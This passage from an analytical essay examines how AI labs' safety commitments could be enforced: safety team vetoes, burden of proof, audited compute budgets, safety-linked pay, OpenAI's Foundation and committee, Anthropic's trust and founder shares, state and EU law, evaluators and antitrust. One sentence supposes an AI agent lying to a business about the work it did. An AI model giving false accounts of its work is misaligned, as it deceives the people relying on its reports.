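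Separation is also less useful to a safety team than to a new product unit, because the safety team needs the old business to change, while the product unit mainly needs to be left alone. *The Other Disruption* describes the difficulty of bringing a technology back into the parent's main operations, and a safety team faces that difficulty from the start. If Superalignment had received its full 20% and found a better way to control AI models, OpenAI would still have had to use it in models it wanted to sell, perhaps with some loss of speed or quality. A well-funded research team with no authority could also make a company look careful without affecting any of its launches.

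The closest parallel to a lab's product team is USA Today's executives, who had little reason to help the website until Curley tied their pay to its success. The safety team can delay the product team's launch, but the product team gets nothing for helping the safety team. Facebook's integrity teams had staff and money, but senior executives decided whether to adopt their proposals.

### A veto over launches

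A veto would give the safety team the authority it lacks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend holding back a model, and the company's leadership decides.

Banks provide the best evidence on internal controls of this kind. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored large US banking companies on how strong and independent their risk management was, using signs such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. The risk officers may not have caused all of the difference, because cautious banks are also more likely to appoint powerful ones. Still, these results are more encouraging than anything in the record of advisory safety teams.

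A veto would be harder to use at a lab than at a bank, because a loan officer whose loan is vetoed can find another borrower, while a lab may have only one flagship model to launch. On the earlier assumptions, a veto at Anthropic would cost about $0.26 billion a week. A head of safety whom the chief executive could dismiss at will might never use the veto. She would need a fixed term, or a rule that only the board can remove her.

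### Putting the burden of proof on the product team

A safety team with a veto still has to find the fault. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous fault, and that a week of testing catches half of these faults. When a test finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault falls only from 10% to about 5%. If the safety team must show that a model is dangerous, the lab launches it. If the product team must show that the chance is below 1%, the lab waits until its tests can catch about 91% of faults. Cutting the testing time helps the product team under the first rule but delays the launch under the second.

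High-risk industries already do something like this with safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases don't always prevent accidents. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

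A lab's product team would face the same temptation, with more money at stake. The burden of proof helps only if someone who doesn't benefit from the launch judges the argument. The standard also has to be one the product team could meet, because otherwise the lab would stop launching models or, more probably, ignore the rule.

### Audited budgets

The 20% promise failed partly because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. A better promise would state the share of chip-hours for each quarter, whether the total includes chips that serve customers, what work counts as safety, and what happens to computing power the team doesn't use. An outside auditor could then publish the actual share and keep the details confidential. Labs already record how they use their chips, so the audit should be cheap.

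The weak point of a protected budget would be its definition of safety work. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and a lab that counted such overheads could probably reach a 20% target without doing any long-term research. William Evans and Ping Zhang found that when US states reserve lottery profits for schools, school spending rises by less than a dollar for each dollar the lottery provides, because legislators put in less from other sources. A lab could likewise keep its promised budget for one team and cut safety work elsewhere. Even an honest audit of spending would not show whether the research affects the lab's launches.

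### Pay tied to safety

USA Today and Ciba Vision both changed executives' bonuses when they reorganised, so pay may have contributed to their success, though O'Reilly and Tushman cannot separate its effect from that of the other changes. The effect of safety bonuses depends heavily on how safety is measured. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and called it the best year for safety in its history, because its overall rate of incidents had been low. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

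A lab that paid bonuses for a low rate of harmful answers could make the same mistake, since common small failures are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Such a bonus would also give staff a reason not to look for problems. Rewarding them for finding serious faults before launch would be safer, as software companies do when they pay outsiders to report security flaws.

The amounts would also have to be large. After hackers repeatedly broke into Microsoft's systems, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, and it fell from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, because most of it was in shares. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also hold much of their wealth in shares, and the next launch may affect the value of those shares more than it affects any bonus. A lab could hold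 back some of the shares for several years and cancel them after a serious incident. Since 2015, British banks have had to keep the right to reclaim bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years. But an AI executive might expect a successful launch to be worth more than the shares at risk, especially if the harm would appear only after the lab could no longer cancel them.

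## Can boards, owners or the law hold a lab to its word?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that could, directly or indirectly, hold back a model even if the people selling it objected, but there is no public record of either body doing so. US state laws mainly require labs to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and the fines are tiny compared with the revenue from a new model. The European Union can demand that a lab take a model off the market, but it has had this power only since August 2026.

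### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors' first duty was to OpenAI's mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees had financial as well as personal loyalties at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

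The directors' motives are disputed. Fortune mentions reports that safety was part of the reason. A law firm reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, and in its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because directors can't judge whether a product is safe to launch if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

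The episode shows that a board's legal power may have little effect when the staff can leave together and a rich partner has offered to hire them. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept a launch condition, because the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model.

Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several US states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling ice cream in the territories. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the arrangement with the board had been "ill-considered", because the board could do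 Unilever any amount of damage and was hard to remove. But a board can't enforce an expensive promise unless it can do some damage to the company, and Unilever still found a way around the board's decision.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 it turned the commercial company into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion.

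The attorneys general secured a stronger role for the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had formed in 2024. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the release is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

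On paper, this is much more power than OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has. But when the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Altman was one of them. The Foundation also depends on its shares to fund its charitable work, so a costly delay would leave it with less to give away.

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee's role in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear. Executives may withdraw a weak model themselves if they expect the committee to reject it, so the committee's power could matter even when it isn't formally used, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happens.

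### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation long before OpenAI's business became one, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status is not enough. The status lets directors put the public first, but it doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to use that freedom.

The trust is supposed to provide that reason. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect four of the company's seven directors through a special share known as Class T. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), four of the five trustee seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher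 Stubbs joined in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters less if the trustees get good technical advice, and their power to commission outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports should help.

The trust cannot stop a launch itself. According to the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It also can't dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To block a model that Dario Amodei wanted to release, the trustees would have to learn of the problem, persuade or replace their four directors, and rely on the board to overrule him. They could probably do this during a delay of several months, but would struggle to do it in the week before a launch.

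The trust has used its power to choose directors, appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a launch.

### Who can overrule the trust?

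Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. When the company went public in November 2026, it issued them one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many ordinary shares exist. They hold it through Founder LLC and decide by majority how to vote it. The share lets them elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had not had extra voting power before.

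Unlike at Meta or SpaceX, no single founder controls the company under this arrangement. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

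The founders include Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether Anthropic's risk assessments are good enough. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The people who launch models could therefore overrule the trust that is meant to supervise them. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

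Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could already change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which called the provision a failsafe. The required majority grew over time. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reading of the earlier charter, however, concluded that the Class T share would last until the trust gave it up, and that Anthropic could not disempower its holder before then. Both readings may be right, since the first concerns the trust's own rules and the second its share.

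Some check on the trustees is reasonable, because five people who answer to nobody could make a terrible decision. But OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests employees are a doubtful choice. Much of their wealth is in shares, and a dispute with the trust would probably come when a delay threatened the share price. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most, and some have publicly criticised the company for weakening its promises, but they have never had to choose between the trust and the founders.

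| Who | Can they stop a launch? | Who can remove them? | Has anyone seen them do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | The company's directors, whom the Foundation appoints | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but its internal decision is not public |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | The Foundation's board | No |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Yes | The board | Yes, he announced delays in November 2026 |
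| Anthropic's board | Yes, by overruling or replacing the chief executive | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | No |
| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | The trustees choose their own successors | No, but it has appointed directors |

### What the stock market listing changed

Ordinary shareholders together have 49.9% of the vote but, according to the prospectus, generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder decision. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but strategic partners like these mostly hold non-voting shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict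 with its financial interests, even in the long term.

Shielding a company from its shareholders protects safety only if they would have asked for less of it, and sometimes they ask for more. Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the subject. Anthropic's founders could ignore a similar campaign as easily as they could ignore a demand for faster launches.

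The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost each founder $400 million personally, plus $1.6 billion that would have gone to charity. People that rich may not care much about losing $400 million, but they may care more about the money for charity, and they could easily persuade themselves that launching on time does the most good.

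The listing also raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei argued that a stronger financial position made it easier to resist commercial pressure. That is true for the next year or so. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, The Tech Portal reports, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments come due within 12 months. But its commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It can pay for those only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so a delay of weeks would strain its finances far less than one of years.

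Going public makes it easier for shareholders to take Anthropic to court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its mission. They need just $2 million worth of shares if the company is listed, but at least 2% of the shares if it is private, which for Anthropic would have meant about $22 billion worth at the offer price. They would still probably lose, because the law protects almost any decision that directors make on good information and without a conflict of interest. A person harmed by a model can't bring this kind of claim without owning enough shares.

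### State laws that make promises binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

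Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or whether they are following their frameworks, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

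SB 53 turns a voluntary framework into a legal duty, so xAI would now face legal risk if it exceeded its published limit on dishonesty, as it did in 2025. But a lab can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause promise legally. The law also gives labs some reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. If OpenAI's critics are right about GPT-5.3-Codex, that release broke the law as well as OpenAI's framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous, and a court might accept that defence.

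The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It probably would not protect a researcher who took concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact that preceded the dismissals at OpenAI in 2026.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines, so neither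 state can stop a lab from releasing a model just because it is dangerous.

Neither law requires a lab to hire an outside auditor, though Illinois has tried to fill that gap with its own audit law. How much audits achieve depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. A lab that picks its own auditor and can replace it the next year would be repeating the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

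State AI laws may also be changed or struck down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### Europe's power to order a withdrawal

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

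The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that refuse. No other measure described here gives a public authority this power over a model.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to its models. Signatories promise to hold back or withdraw a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable. But the developer writes the criteria for that judgement, so the Commission would have to show that the criteria were inadequate or that the developer had ignored them.

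### What a breach costs

On the earlier assumptions, each week of delay to a new flagship model costs Anthropic about $0.26 billion in revenue. The table compares that figure with the largest fine under each law. The larger European amount assumes Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 equals its third-quarter revenue, which would bring the year's total to about $50 billion.

| Measure | Largest fine | Equivalent delay to a launch |
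|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | About two hours |
| EU AI Act, on 2025 revenue | About $140 million | Almost four days |
| EU AI Act, on 2026 revenue | About $1.5 billion | Almost six weeks |

The Californian fine alone would not deter a lab that cared only about money, even if the lab were certain to get caught. But one careless launch could involve several violations, and a finding that the lab had broken the law would probably hurt it more, through private lawsuits and damage to its reputation, than the fine itself. Even so, the state laws work mainly by exposing a lab's conduct. The European fines are large enough to affect a launch decision directly, at least if the lab thinks the Commission will impose them.

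### Promises as deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that breaks a promise usually isn't fined for a first offence, but is placed under an order that may last 20 years. Breaking that order can lead to large fines. Facebook settled with the commission in 2012 over its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

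To win, the commission has to show that the false claim would matter to a reasonable consumer's decisions. It could plausibly show this for a promise about how ChatGPT treats children or handles people's private data. It would have a harder time with a promise to protect model weights from foreign spies, because few subscribers have heard of such a promise. Consumer law is therefore weakest at enforcing the labs' most expensive promises, which concern catastrophic risks.

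Investors may be better placed to complain. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the US securities regulator's charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Anthropic now faces the same kind of liability, and OpenAI will too if it lists its shares. But a plaintiff needs to point to a specific statement that was false or misleading when the company made it. Amodei's promise to pace training and deployment is so open-ended that it would be hard to prove false in court. A false claim that a model had passed a particular test would expose the company to much more legal risk.

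Nobody appears to have paid a fine yet under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and New York's law has not taken effect. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Courts have not yet decided how much legal weight a published safety commitment carries. The lawsuits that Florida and California brought against OpenAI in June and November may be the first real test, but both are recent.

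### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who could discover a breach much sooner than a court could. Such evaluators might have settled some disputes over past launches, such as whether Google ran extra tests on Deep Think before updating it.

Regulators have stationed examiners inside large banks for decades. The US banking regulator had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the regulator poorly informed about the trades and had raised its own risk limits when the losses breached them. Working on site was not enough, because the examiners still relied on the bank to point them to the right documents.

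AI evaluators would start from a weaker position than bank examiners, who work for an agency that can fine the bank and restrict its business. METR and Apollo Research, the evaluators OpenAI has chosen, are private organisations that a lab has invited in. They have reputations to protect, and a lab that threw them out would attract suspicion, but an evaluator that expects to need another invitation next year has a reason to soften its report. The arrangement would be more convincing if the lab could not end it early and could remove only secrets from what the evaluator published.

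The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on private checks too. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and described it as a deal to "self-police" AI development, according to the Associated Press. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so for them the auditor is the main addition. The accord has no legal force, and breaking it carries no fine. It resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, which also had broad principles and no penalties. However, a company that falsely claimed in public to comply could face a deception case, which gives the accord slightly more force than its terms alone provide.

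### Would more competition help?

Competition usually pushes a firm to stop protecting an old product, but the labs say it makes safety commitments harder to keep. Evidence from other industries largely supports this claim, at least when the harm falls on people other than the customer.

Vehicle emissions tests are a good example, because drivers want their cars to pass but other people breathe the fumes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and three colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed, so strict testing hurt their business.

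In English hospitals, by contrast, Zack Cooper and colleagues found in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) that after patients gained more choice of hospital in 2006, death rates from heart attacks fell faster in areas with more competition. Other researchers have disputed how much competition contributed. But the result makes sense, because patients choosing a hospital are themselves at risk, and the government fixed prices so that hospitals could not win patients by being cheaper.

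AI models can resemble either the hospitals or the garages, depending on who is harmed. If an agent lies to a business about the work it did, the business suffers and can buy from another lab, so competition should cost the first lab sales. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the paying customer loses nothing and may prefer a lab whose models refuse less often. Breaking up the labs or funding new ones would probably make agents more reliable, but it would not make anyone safer from a misused model unless the law also set a minimum standard.

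Anthropic's pretraining delay and OpenAI's pauses were all unilateral, so the labs' claim that they can't slow down alone is still too strong. Labs have so far been able to delay for several weeks despite competition, though a lab with a lead of a few months would lose it by delaying for a year.

### Slowing down together

Amodei's proposal for the industry to coordinate its pace would help with longer delays. If every lab waited, the four-week delay in the earlier example would cost Anthropic about $1.0 billion instead of $4.4 billion. The delay would also prevent more harm, since criminals could not use a rival's new model instead. Governments would have to extend any agreement to other countries, or the labs that signed it could lose their lead to those that hadn't.

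Under US antitrust law, competitors who agree to hold back products risk being treated as a cartel. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A good motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law left no room to argue that competition itself was dangerous.

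The suspicion behind this rule is well founded. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers used legitimate technical discussions about the same equipment to hold back a cleaner product. AI labs discussing safety could similarly end up agreeing to delay a better safeguard that one of them had developed.

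Antitrust law leaves the labs some options. They may share safety research and lobby together for a law that binds them all, and delaying a model to comply with such a law isn't collusion. Each may also announce its own conditions for pausing, as long as the announcements don't hide a private deal. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act could cover an agreement to slow down, since it is mostly about increasing production, but Congress could remove the doubt by passing a narrow exemption.

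A safe exemption would cover only the training or release of models above a stated danger threshold, last for a limited time, and leave the labs competing on price. Someone outside the labs would have to decide when the threshold applied. Embedded evaluators could check that every lab had stopped. They should tell rivals only whether a lab is complying, because details of its progress could help rivals set prices and, according to Armstrong's race model, lead them to take more risks.

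### Who gains from coordination?

Critics object that regulation and coordination protect the companies already in the lead. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek out regulation and shape it to keep newcomers out. Compliance also costs a small company more in proportion to its revenue. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022). People may have been better off without some of those apps.

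This is a strong argument against requiring every developer to get a licence, but a weaker one against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The European rules have no such exemption for small companies, but most of them can't afford to train a model above the threshold for the strictest category.

Coordinated pacing could hurt the leading labs instead of protecting them. If the leaders paused for three months while others continued, open models could close most of the four-month gap between them and the leaders. The leaders would keep their advantage only if the pause also stopped the companies behind them, so an agreement that prevents newcomers from catching up deserves much more suspicion than one that restricts only the most advanced models. Leaders might still gain from a pause, at their customers' expense, if it let them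 spend less on training and halted the rapid fall in prices.

Both dangers are real, so an agreement the labs write among themselves is the least attractive kind. The treaty on CFCs worked even though DuPont gained from it, because governments set the limits and independent scientists could measure the result. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the ozone measurements, and the people best able to build one mostly work for the labs or depend on them for access to models.
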